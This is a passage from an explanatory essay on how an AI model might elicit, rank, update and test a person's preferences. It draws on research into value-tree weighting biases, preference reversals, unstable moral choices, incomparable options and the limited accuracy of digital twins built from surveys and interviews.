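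With or without a tree, 300 items have 299 independent weights. The tree helps because Ruth never has to compare more than ten things at once.

But the shape of the tree can distort her weights. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, analysed the weights from 61 real environmental and energy decisions. They found signs of an asymmetry bias, in which objectives get more weight if they share their branch with fewer others. Suppose Ruth's tree has two attributes under housing and eight under health. If she gives each branch about half the weight, each housing attribute will get about 25% and each health attribute about 6%, even if she cares about all ten equally. Marttunen and colleagues also cite experiments in which an objective received more weight when it was higher in the tree.

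*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* attributes such biases to people starting from equal weights and adjusting too little. It tested this explanation by asking employees of an electric utility to set weights both with a value tree and without one, and the results fitted the explanation. But Marttunen and colleagues found no general tendency towards equal weights in real decisions, so the cause of the biases is less certain than their existence.

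The assistant can check for the bias by comparing attributes from different branches directly. If the tree implies that Ruth values a quieter street four times as much as a shorter wait at the clinic, the assistant can ask her whether that is right.

### Ranking only what comes up

No decision involves all 300 items at once. Choosing the best of n options takes n − 1 error-free comparisons, because each comparison has one loser and every option except the best must lose at least once. Choosing among five apartments therefore takes four comparisons, and the other 295 items can stay unranked.

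Suppose the assistant makes 200 decisions a year, each with three options. Asking Ruth about all of them would take 400 answers, or an hour over the year. If it has a rough model of her preferences, it can make the easy decisions itself and ask her only about the close ones. The questions also concern real options, which helps because, as Liao and colleagues point out, people often work out their preferences while making a decision.

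But an assistant that puts off its questions needs Ruth to be available later. It can't ask her about surgery while she is under anaesthetic, and an apartment may be gone before she replies. Alanazi and colleagues note that a fuller profile is also useful when a person's first choice is unavailable. The assistant should therefore use its advance questions on decisions it may have to make quickly or without her.

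### Three hundred items in two hours

Suppose Ruth gives the assistant two hours, enough for 800 answers, to learn her preferences among 300 items, 60 from each of her five domains. The items include particular charities, types of lease and ways of treating her knee. If 10% of her answers are wrong, the 800 answers provide at most 425 bits of information, about a fifth of the 2,041 needed for a full ranking. The assistant can't rank all 300 items whatever it asks, so it combines several shortcuts.

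| Step | Answers | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about each domain to find about six important attributes, any absolute limits and any exceptions | – | 20 |
| Compare invented options within each domain, 40 pairs per domain | 200 | 30 |
| Compare improvements in different domains | 40 | 6 |
| Compare real items that the model finds hardest to separate | 200 | 30 |
| Compare random pairs of items, and keep the answers for testing | 100 | 15 |
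| Take breaks | – | 19 |

The 40 pairs per domain match the number Zilberstein and colleagues needed for six weights. Comparing six attributes at once would probably take Ruth longer than nine seconds, so each question should show only two or three, as in a partial-profile design. The assistant should start with the domains where she has a decision coming up, in case she stops early.

After two hours, the assistant has weights for about 30 attributes and can score all 300 items, plus new ones with the same attributes. The scores show which items are clearly near the top or bottom, and the weights show roughly how much Ruth would give up in one domain for an improvement in another. If the assistant predicts 80 of the 100 test answers correctly, its accuracy on similar pairs is probably between 72% and 88%.

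At 80% accuracy, the assistant would still get about 9,000 of the 44,850 pairs among the 300 items wrong, mostly pairs with similar scores. It will also miss most exceptions that Ruth doesn't mention in conversation, because each item appears in only one or two of the 200 comparisons between real items. With six attributes in each of five domains, there are 75 two-way interactions within domains alone, and 40 questions per domain are too few to estimate both those and the weights. The assistant should therefore record items with similar scores as unranked, and ask Ruth about them when a decision depends on their order.

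## When a person's answers change or conflict

The methods so far assume that Ruth has a ranking and sometimes misreports it. If she answers the same question differently in March and April, a Bradley-Terry model treats the difference as noise. But she may have changed her mind, or had no preference until the assistant asked.

### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order.

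In the second of two studies, 52 people gave an answer other than their usual one 12 to 14% of the time on three pairs that divided opinion, and at most 1% of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed. The paper's estimate for controversial pairs across both studies is about 10 to 18%. Two answers from the same person conflict more often than these rates. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time will give matching answers on two occasions only 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of the time.

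In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 people through three to five sessions of a similar task, usually about two days apart. People departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. A person's models tended to agree less the further apart the sessions were, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

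Two models of the same person will disagree somewhat even if the person chooses consistently, because each model is fitted to only 60 answers. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by simulating people who followed a fixed rule. Models of two sessions by the same simulated person made the same prediction for 89% of possible pairs, compared with 80% for two sessions by the same real person and 73% for two different people. So about half of the disagreement between a real person's models came from the fitting, and the rest probably came from changes in how the person chose.

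People whose answers change are also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared the 153 people whose answers and models both changed most with the 147 who were stable on both. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group when each person had their own model, and 5 points higher when a single model was trained on everyone's answers.

### Noise, fatigue, shortcuts and changes of mind

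The best-supported explanation for changed answers is that the person valued the options almost equally. On the controversial pairs, Boerstler and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found a similar pattern when ten people compared AI answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 74% of cases where their first preference was strong, and in 59% where it was slight.

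Carelessness explains less of the inconsistency. In the second kidney study, people had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when their answer differed from their usual one, as on one pair where they took 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1.

Other people seem to simplify how they decide. The stable group in the study by Keswani and colleagues relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right. An assistant also has to ask for reasons. The interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) show one way to do this. Participants rated how well each of five strategies described their decisions. The strategies included following their gut,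 applying if-then rules and adding up weights.

| Explanation | What the answers look like | How the assistant can check |
|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | Changes go both ways, mostly between options with similar scores | Make one option clearly better and see whether the answers settle |
| Fatigue | Changes come late in a session, and Ruth considers fewer attributes | Repeat the questions at the start of another session |
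| Simpler rule | Ruth considers fewer attributes even when she is fresh | Show her a case in which the rule ignores something important |
| Change of mind | Related answers move in the same direction and stay there | Ask what changed, and ask again a few weeks later |

A single changed answer is weak evidence of a change of mind. Suppose Ruth used to choose a permanent contract over higher pay 86% of the time. Six months later, the assistant thinks there is a 5% chance that she has changed her mind and would now choose higher pay 86% of the time. If she chooses higher pay once, the probability of a change rises to

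(0.05 × 0.86) / (0.05 × 0.86 + 0.95 × 0.14) = 24%

A second such answer on another day raises it to 67%, and a third to 92%. If Ruth's usual answer had been only 60% reliable, three contrary answers would raise it to 15%. The 5% is a guess, and the calculation assumes that she doesn't remember and repeat her last answer.

### When the question shapes the answer

Answers can also conflict because the assistant asked in two different ways. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between a bet with a high chance of winning and a bet with a larger prize, and later to put a price on each. People who chose the bet with the higher chance of winning often put a higher price on the other bet.

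*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) reports a repeat of the experiment with real money in a Las Vegas casino. In one pair of bets, the safer bet had a 10 in 12 chance of winning 16 chips and otherwise lost 2. The riskier bet had a 5 in 12 chance of winning 48 chips and otherwise lost 12. Both were worth 13 chips on average.

Across all the favourable pairs of bets that Lichtenstein and Slovic analysed, players chose the safer bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they later put a higher price on the riskier one. When they had chosen the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one only 10% of the time. We wouldn't expect random mistakes to go so heavily in one direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds.

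Later studies confirmed the effect and extended it beyond gambling. Kim and Hoffman, in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, let people watch the bets played first, which made reversals less common but did not eliminate them. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found a similar effect in three studies with 500 people. Participants favored a treatment's effectiveness over quality of life more strongly when they adjusted one treatment to match another than when they chose between treatments or rated them.

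Noise does play a part in preference reversals. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, found that people took longer over choices that they later reversed, which suggests those choices were hard. Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, let people either pay a small fee to pick an option or have a computer pick one at random for free. Most people left at least some choices to the computer, so they knew they had no firm preference in those cases. But when the researchers simulated the experiment with the same randomness in choices and prices, they got fewer reversals than people had actually made. They matched the results only by estimating the randomness separately for each type of question.

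If Ruth's assistant asks what salary would make up for a long commute, her answer may give too much weight to money. The assistant should ask her to choose between jobs if that is the decision she will face. If it also asks for a salary, it should keep both answers and note how it got each one.

### Is there a stable core?

Some psychologists conclude that people often construct a preference when asked, instead of recalling one they already have. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to the ratings that developers use to train language models. One person rated the same AI reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The paper calls this a non-attitude, an answer with no opinion behind it.

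Researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had given the same AI answer ratings at least 15 points apart. They classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot. These percentages do not show how common non-attitudes are in general, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings and had to judge the reason for each inconsistency.

The usual reply is that people have stable values but express them badly. Lichtenstein and Slovic themselves thought that the effort of combining different kinds of information could make people "do an injustice" to their underlying values. They also designed both bets in a pair to have the same average value, so the choices were close to ties. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some preferences are genuine, and expect these to last, stay the same when a question is reworded, predict behaviour and fit with the person's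 related attitudes.

The kidney studies give this reply only limited support. People were most consistent about the pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and those answers reveal little about how people differ. The studies also lasted about two weeks, so they cannot show which preferences last for years. The finding that people's most important values tend to be more stable over two years is better evidence, but it concerns broad values rather than specific trade-offs.

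The direction of a preference is probably more stable than its strength. Asking a gambler to price a bet changes how much the prize counts against the odds, but the gambler still prefers a larger prize. Ruth's assistant can be fairly confident that she likes short commutes, but much less confident that each minute is worth $250 to her.

### Options that cannot be ranked

Sometimes a person wavers because neither option is better and the two aren't equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

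An assistant can use the small-improvement argument to test whether a person values two options exactly equally. Suppose Ruth cannot choose between the hospital job at $90,000 and the clinic job at $82,000. The assistant asks her to imagine that the hospital pays $90,500. She would prefer that to $90,000, so if the original jobs were exactly equal to her, she should now prefer the hospital job to the clinic job. If she still can't choose, the original jobs were not exactly equal to her.

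Philosophers disagree about what this shows. One of the jobs may be better for her, but she may lack the information to tell. Or "better" may be a vague word with borderline cases, like "bald". Ruth Chang argues that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal, a fourth relation she calls being "on a par".

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) argue against incomparability. They show that, given some plausible background assumptions, accepting it means rejecting one of two appealing principles. The first is that one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The second is that a gamble is better if it clearly improves some people's prospects and leaves everyone else's equally good.

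Their argument is about what is better, but Ruth's assistant has to learn what she prefers. Even if every pair of jobs has a correct ranking, she may not have a ranking of her own. The assistant should find any information she lacks, but if she has all the facts and still can't choose, more questions about the same pair won't help.

Experiments suggest that such gaps are common. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) found that about half of its participants chose as if their preferences were incomplete. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), people who could put off a choice departed from standard theory mostly by hesitating rather than by contradicting themselves. But *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found both incomplete and intransitive preferences in the same data, so letting Ruth abstain may not remove every cycle from her answers.

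### What forced choices hide

If the assistant doesn't let Ruth abstain, her answers will look like preferences even where she has none. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups the same 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. One group had to pick a patient, while the other could also choose to flip a coin, and did so 30% of the time.

| How the researchers count the votes | Share for the more popular patient |
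|---|---|
| Coin allowed, leaving out coin flips | 89% |
| Coin allowed, counting each flip as half a vote for each patient | 77% |
| Coin not allowed | 83% |

Ruth's forced answers matched neither way of counting the coin flips. The assistant therefore can't infer her unforced answers by assuming either that she guessed or that her undecided answers would have followed her decided ones.

The difference was larger for two patients who were identical except that one had three alcoholic drinks a week and the other had four. Most people flipped a coin when they were allowed to, but when they had to choose, they overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the forced choices would give the two patients very different scores, although most people apparently thought that one extra drink a week should not decide who gets a kidney.

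People may also abstain because both options are good, because both are bad, or because each is better in some way. McElfresh and colleagues tested formulas for these reasons and found that no single formula fit everyone. When Ruth says "cannot say", the assistant should ask why. If both apartments are bad, it should look for a third, and if they are nearly identical, it can pick either.

The assistant shouldn't treat every changed answer as a sign of indifference. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) quotes Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak's 1959 warning that doing so would "probably make indifference all-pervasive".

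### Storing ranges instead of single numbers

The assistant can record a gap as a range. Suppose it varies the hospital's salary and keeps the clinic's at $82,000. Ruth definitely chooses the clinic when the hospital pays $88,000 or less, and the hospital when it pays $93,000 or more. She cannot choose at salaries in between. The clinic saves her 35 minutes each way, so she values each minute of one-way commute at between $6,000 / 35 = $171 and $11,000 / 35 = $314.

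This range means something different from the similar-looking 95% interval of $180 to $320 from her sixteen job choices. More answers would narrow the interval, but the range would stay wide if Ruth has no exact rate.

The assistant then ranks one job above another only if it is better at both ends of the range. Suppose a university offers her $84,000 with a 50-minute commute. The clinic pays $2,000 less, but the time it saves is worth at least $6,000 to her, so the clinic ranks higher. The hospital also ranks above the university, because it pays more for the same commute. The assistant doesn't rank the clinic and the hospital against each other, because the hospital pays $8,000 more and the time the clinic saves could be worth anywhere from $6,000 to $11,000. The result is a partial order, which is a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked.

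When there are hundreds of options, a partial order can reduce the number of questions the assistant asks, because it doesn't have to resolve every close pair. But if the ranges are wide, many pairs stay unranked, and the assistant has to refer more decisions back to Ruth.

### Keeping the profile up to date

An assistant that expects answers to change can follow a simple routine:

1. Repeat about one question in ten on another day, with the options in a different order.
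2. Allow "cannot say" and record the reason.
3. Store every answer with its date, its wording and the type of question.
4. When two answers conflict, show Ruth both. Ask whether she changed her mind, made a mistake, had different situations in mind or cannot say.
5. Replace an old preference only after she confirms the change, or after several new answers on different days point the same way.

If Ruth gives 800 answers, repeating one in ten adds 80 questions, or about 12 minutes. If 20% of her repeated answers differ, the true rate across all her answers is probably between 11% and 29%. The rate indicates how far to trust the profile as a whole, but not which of its 300 items have changed. The assistant can't keep asking about all of them, so it should start with old answers that could affect a coming decision. A change in one of Ruth's broader priorities will show up in several answers.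 If she starts choosing riskier savings, shorter leases and temporary jobs, she probably cares less about security now. A change in only one of those answers is more likely to be noise.

Giving older answers less weight is simpler, but it can discard preferences that haven't changed. If the weight halves every year, an answer from three years ago counts for an eighth as much as one from today, whether it was about a favourite café or refusing surgery. The assistant should let answers about tastes fade faster than answers about firm limits, and ask Ruth before dropping a limit.

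When the assistant reviews a conflict with Ruth, she might accept a mistaken record of her views. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which people did not notice when researchers swapped their stated preference for its opposite. The assistant should therefore show her the original question and her exact answer, not a summary.

Ruth may also see no conflict between her answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen one bet over another three times but had bid more for the other bet every time. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said yes. If Ruth is content with both answers, the assistant can keep both and use the one that came from the type of question most like the decision.

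### Which answer to follow

Suppose Ruth decides in January to have a knee operation. In June, the night before surgery, she tells her assistant to cancel. The assistant could follow her earlier decision, her later one, or the one she would make after thinking it over.

The assistant might follow her earlier decision because she made it calmly, with time to consider the facts, and may only be frightened now. But she may also have learned something since January, and she is the one who will have the operation. Following the decision she would make on reflection seems to avoid both problems, but the assistant has to guess what that is. Helping her reflect can also change her answer, as the interviews about respect showed.

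Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should decide which answers to follow based on why the person's answers changed. If someone ignores more features because she is tired, the system should probably rely on the choices she made when she was considering all of them. If she has worked out what matters to her, it should follow her later choices. If she is still making up her mind, it should keep asking. They also point out that existing methods each suit one kind of change. Some give recent choices more weight, and others treat inconsistent choices as noise.

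The assistant often won't know why Ruth's answers differ, so it should also consider how serious a mistake would be. For a restaurant booking, it can follow her latest answer, because she can easily change it back. For the operation, it should tell her what she said in January and ask what has changed. If she still wants to cancel, it should cancel, because she can book another operation but can't undo one. If she can't answer, it should use the last decision she made when she knew the relevant facts, and tell whoever is acting for her that she had wavered.

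Ruth can also set the rule herself in advance. She might let the assistant act on her latest answer about food and travel, but require two answers a week apart before it gives up a permanent job on her behalf. She will at least have chosen the rule before the disagreement began, but this doesn't settle the dispute, since she may later want to change the rule.

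## Testing the profile on unseen questions

Ruth has now answered hundreds of questions, and her assistant has a profile that fits her answers. The fit is weak evidence that the profile describes her values accurately, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any set of answers. A better test is to use the profile to predict her answers to new questions, then ask her those questions and compare.

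### Holding out a whole domain

In the two-hour plan for 300 items, the assistant kept 100 answers for testing. Those questions came from the same five domains as the rest, so they test only how well the profile predicts Ruth's answers within those domains. To test whether it also works in a new domain, the assistant can build a trial profile from her answers about work, housing, health and money, and use it to predict her answers about charities. It does this five times, leaving out a different domain each time, and then builds the final profile from all her answers.

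Some test questions will overlap with what the profile already states, and the assistant should drop them. If Ruth has said that she gives to a hospice every December, predicting that she gives to charity shows only that the assistant can look up the answer. The assistant also needs new questions if it changes the profile after seeing the test results.

### Why average error misleads

Researchers often measure accuracy by dividing the error by the length of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. On a scale from 0 to 10, predicting 7 when the answer is 8 scores 90%. In the table below, Ruth rates her agreement with four statements, and so does Leo, who prefers lively streets. One predictor uses the average answer for everyone, and the other uses a profile of each person.

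| Statement | Average answer | Ruth's answer | Leo's answer | Profile's prediction for Ruth | Profile's prediction for Leo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I would take less pay for a permanent contract | 7 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| I would pay extra for a quiet street | 6 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| I would put most of my savings in shares | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| I would move to a city where I knew nobody | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

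Both predictors are off by 1 every time, so both score 90%. But the average answer contains no information about either person, while the profile correctly predicts whether each answer is above or below average. Correlating the predictions with one person's answers across the four statements doesn't show this difference either. Some statements are more popular than others, so the average answers correlate at 0.99 with Ruth's answers and 0.89 with Leo's.

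To remove this advantage, the assistant subtracts the item mean, the average answer that people in general give to a question, from both the answer and the prediction. Ruth's deviations are then +1, +1, −1 and −1. The average-answer predictor always predicts 0, so it explains none of these deviations. The profile predicts +2, +2, −2 and −2, and the squared correlation between its predictions and the actual deviations is 100%. The correlation is perfect even though the predicted deviations are twice as large as Ruth's, so the assistant should also check the average error.

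*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same problem when language models predicted personality scores from people's writing. Many models had a low average error because they predicted similar scores for everyone.

### What to compare the score with

As with the latent profiles, a score is hard to interpret until the assistant compares it with the scores from the most common answers and from other people's profiles. It can get the most common answers from public surveys or by asking a hundred other people. Suppose the profile predicts 80 of Ruth's 100 test answers and the most common answer predicts 73. Only the questions on which the two predictions differ can show which is better. If they differ on 19 questions, with the profile right on 13 and the most common answer right on 6, a profile with no real advantage would do at least this well about 8% of the time. With 200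 questions and the same proportions, that chance would fall to about 2%.

Suppose the assistant predicts Ruth's answers from her own profile and from 19 other people's. If her profile were no better than the others, it would still have a 1 in 20 chance of predicting best. The other people should resemble her in age, income and politics. Otherwise, the test may show only that her profile describes the kind of person she is.

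*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a swap test on language models that stood in for 710 people who had met strangers on video calls. Each model rated how much its owner would like the other person. When the model was given the owner's average past rating, its ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the owner's real ones. When it was given someone else's average, the correlation fell to 0.005. The models were using the owner's history, but a simple statistical combination of that history with the rating the model gave without it did at least as well (0.30). A swap test can therefore show that personal information affects a model's ratings, but not that the model uses the information well.

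To find out how high a score could be, the assistant repeats some test questions on another day. Suppose Ruth gives the same answer 86% of the time. The profile's 80% is then 93% of her own consistency, which sounds excellent, but the most common answer reaches 85% of it. A fairer figure is the share of the gap between the baseline and the retest that the profile closes:

(80 − 73) / (86 − 73) = 54%

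The kidney studies showed that people give their usual answer more often than they match their own earlier answers. A profile that always predicted Ruth's usual answer would therefore score higher than her retest agreement.

### Digital twins

The largest tests of whether a profile works across domains use digital twins, language models that answer in a real person's place. In a 2025 policy brief, *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, Park and Zou reported that twins built from interviews matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

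The current version of that study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), was revised in November 2026 and uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each on their life stories and views on society. The twins then answered 150 questions from the long-running US General Social Survey. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

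| Prediction based on | Accuracy | Relative to retest | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The interviews clearly gave the model information about each person. Accuracy was 67.1% even with a random 80% of the transcript removed. Some questions were easy, since the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten and evidence for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

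The twins did less well at predicting choices made with real money. In five economic games, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, twins built from interviews had an average error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as predicting the average choice for everyone. Adding survey answers made the error 0.29. People's own repeated choices differed by 0.21, so better predictions were possible. An assistant that will spend Ruth's money should therefore test its profile on her choices as well as her opinions.

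Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built a public dataset for such tests. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other matters, which took about two and a half hours over four sessions. The twins had to predict answers to 88 other questions from the set, including 40 about whether to buy a product at a given price. People answered these questions twice, with an average retest accuracy of 81.7%. The twins reached 71.7%, or about 88% of that, according to Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*

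### Nineteen new studies

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics including hiring algorithms, privacy, luxury goods and the news. The questions came from outside the profile, so the task is close to what Ruth's assistant has to do. The table shows accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average correlation between the twins' and people's answers to the same question.

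| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Knowing a person's 500 answers raised accuracy by 0.014 over knowing nothing about them, and by an insignificant 0.002 over knowing only their demographics. The answers improved the correlation more, but it was still weak. If answers followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.20 would let the assistant correctly pick which of two people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time. The correlation was also weak with other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best setup reached only 0.23.

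Correlation can also improve much more than accuracy. For people's ratings of how little control they felt they had, the full profiles raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91. The twins became much better at ranking people by their ratings, though their predictions were only slightly closer to the actual answers.

Results look better when the test questions resemble those in the profile. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins of 500 members of a German household survey and held out 183 questions at random, so other questions on the same topics stayed in the profile. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.59. For one of the models, a full profile added 10.8 percentage points over having no information about the person, compared with 1.4 in the 19 new studies. The two tests used different models and questions,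 so the choice of held-out questions probably explains only part of this difference.

Peng and colleagues named five distortions, each of which an assistant's developer can look for.

| Distortion | What the studies found | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation | Twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of 164 outcomes | See whether predictions for different people differ as much as their answers do |
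| Stereotyping | Twins' answers were closer to those of twins that knew only demographics than to the real person's | Replace Ruth's profile with "a pharmacist" of her age and income, and count how many predictions change |
| Representation bias | Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate politics | Compare accuracy across groups, including people like Ruth |
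| Ideological bias | Twins were more trusting of other people and more accepting of hiring algorithms | See whether the errors lean in one direction |
| Hyper-rationality | Twins knew facts that people didn't and more often gave the textbook answer | Include choices in which Ruth ignores standard advice |

Better data can reduce some of these errors. Park and colleagues found that when twins were given only demographic data, their answers matched the person's 61% of the time and matched those of a twin given no information about the person 75% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, they matched the person's 73% of the time and the uninformed twin's 64% of the time. But the extra data did not reduce hyper-rationality in the economic games. Even with such data, if Ruth keeps more cash than an adviser would recommend because it helps her sleep, her twin may still invest it.

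### Splitting an answer into parts

Twins might predict individuals poorly because people's answers are mostly noise, or because the twins miss something stable about each person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) separated these explanations using 49 questions that people in Twin-2K-500 had answered twice, about four weeks apart.

Suppose people's average agreement with a statement about job security is 55 out of 100. Ruth gives 80 the first time and 73 the second. Her answers could break down as follows:

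- The item mean is 55.
- She answers most questions 3 points higher than other people, which is her general deviation.
- She rates this statement another 17 points higher, which is her deviation specific to this question.
- The rest is noise, +5 the first time and −2 the second.

A statistical model can estimate how much each part contributes to the variance in deviations from item means when thousands of people answer many questions twice. Two answers from one person are not enough. The last two columns of the table show how much of each stable part a predictor recovered.

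| Part of the deviation | Share of variance | Recovered by the language model | Recovered by the person's earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, specific to the person and question | 54.8% | 10% | 58% |
| Stable, general to the person | 6.4% | 32% | 88% |
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

Stable signal therefore makes up 61.2% of the variance, and the language model missed most of it. The earlier answer, which the model was not given, recovered only 58% of the specific part because that answer also contained noise.

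Ahn and colleagues also compared the twins with a baseline that predicted each person's answer to an item from the mean of other people's answers. The baseline was more accurate in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. For Twin-2K-500, it reached 92.6% of people's retest accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the twins. The 88% reported earlier is therefore no evidence that the twins captured anything specific to each person.

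Yet in the 19 new studies, the twins' predictions contained personal information. They explained 4.4% of the variance in deviations, and this fell to 0.04% at most when the researchers reassigned each person's predictions to someone else. The twins were less accurate than the baseline partly because the average of their predictions differed from the real average answer by 8.6 points out of 100 on a typical question. A developer could start from the real average and use the twin only to adjust it, but even with the best possible scaling, this would reduce the typical error by only about 3%.

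Ridge regression, a simpler model that makes linear predictions with a penalty on large weights, predicted deviations better from the same records. Ahn and colleagues trained it on some people's records and answers to each test question, then applied it to other people. It explained 15.4% of the variance in deviations in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.3% for the language model, and 9.0% in the new studies, compared with 4.4%. The comparison isn't equal, because the language model was not given anyone's answers to the test questions. But it shows that the records contained more information about each person than the twins used.

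Training language models on people's answers has not solved the problem of predicting answers to new questions. One model trained on 170 social science studies explained 7.6% of the variance in those studies but only 0.7% in 40 others. In the 19 new studies, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model recovered less of the specific part than before because it often assigned answers to the wrong people.

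### Why policy questions were easier

The language model recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variance on ten questions about people's own support for various policies, but only 0.4 points on the 29 questions outside the policy task. People's answers contained similar amounts of stable, specific signal in both sets (55.7 and 49.7 points), so noise alone does not explain the gap.

This is probably because the profiles recorded people's political party and ideology, which are closely related to their views on policy. Ahn and colleagues point out that a profile can help with the specific part only when it contains information relevant to the question. Their comparison can't rule out, however, that the model had relevant information elsewhere and failed to use it. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations for political outcomes than for others, so a political topic is not enough by itself.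 Relevance may also explain why the interview-based twins beat the most common answer so clearly, since the interviews covered many of the survey's topics.

### What a short profile can hold

Broad values can account for more than 6.4 points of the variance, because that figure covers only the general part, a person's tendency to give higher or lower answers to everything. If valuing security raises Ruth's answer about permanent contracts and lowers her answer about shares, both effects count as specific, although they have the same cause. A short list of values can therefore predict part of the specific signal, as long as the assistant knows how each value bears on the question.

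In Twin-2K-500, the ridge regression explained about 15 of the 61 points of stable signal. The other 46 points, or roughly three quarters, would go into the personal term that the assistant adds to a low-rank model for exceptions like Ruth's hospice. A better model might explain some of those points, but these profiles were already much longer than a list of values. In the new studies, shortening the profiles to about a tenth of their length made little difference, but this is weak evidence that the summaries were good, because the long profiles had achieved so little. The same caution applies to VISTA, whose eight questions preserved most of a small gain.

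A short profile should therefore point to Ruth's relevant answers instead of replacing them. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026), a program selected seven survey questions whose answers helped predict whether people would buy a product. Four were about restraint in spending and three were about liking distinctive brands. The researchers tested the model on 30 new people and 20 new products, which is stricter than holding out only one of the two. The model was right 62% of the time with the seven answers and a rule for using them, and 57% of the time with the full record. Scored against the same people's later answers, it was right 63% and 56% of the time, while people's own earlier answers matched their later ones 85% of the time.

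Finding relevant earlier answers helped less across a wider range of topics. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used Dutch people's survey answers from before 2023 to predict their later ones. GPT-5.4 matched 48% of answers with no information about the person, 52% with a summary of their earlier answers, and 53% when it also saw the earlier answers most related to each question. It did best when most people gave the same answer, and worst for people with unusual patterns of answers.

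Ruth's assistant should therefore ask her directly about anything important. Her earlier answer about knee surgery would probably predict her next answer about it better than hundreds of answers about other things.

### Weighting errors by their cost

Suppose the assistant has tested its predictions on each kind of decision it makes for Ruth. The losses in the table are rough estimates of how much a wrong choice would harm her, financially or otherwise.

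| Kind of decision | Decisions a year | Error rate in tests | Loss per error | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries, routes and appointments | 150 | 10% | $2 | $30 |
| Larger purchases, donations and transfers of savings | 45 | 20% | $100 | $900 |
| Jobs, homes and surgery | 5 | 40% | $5,000 | $10,000 |

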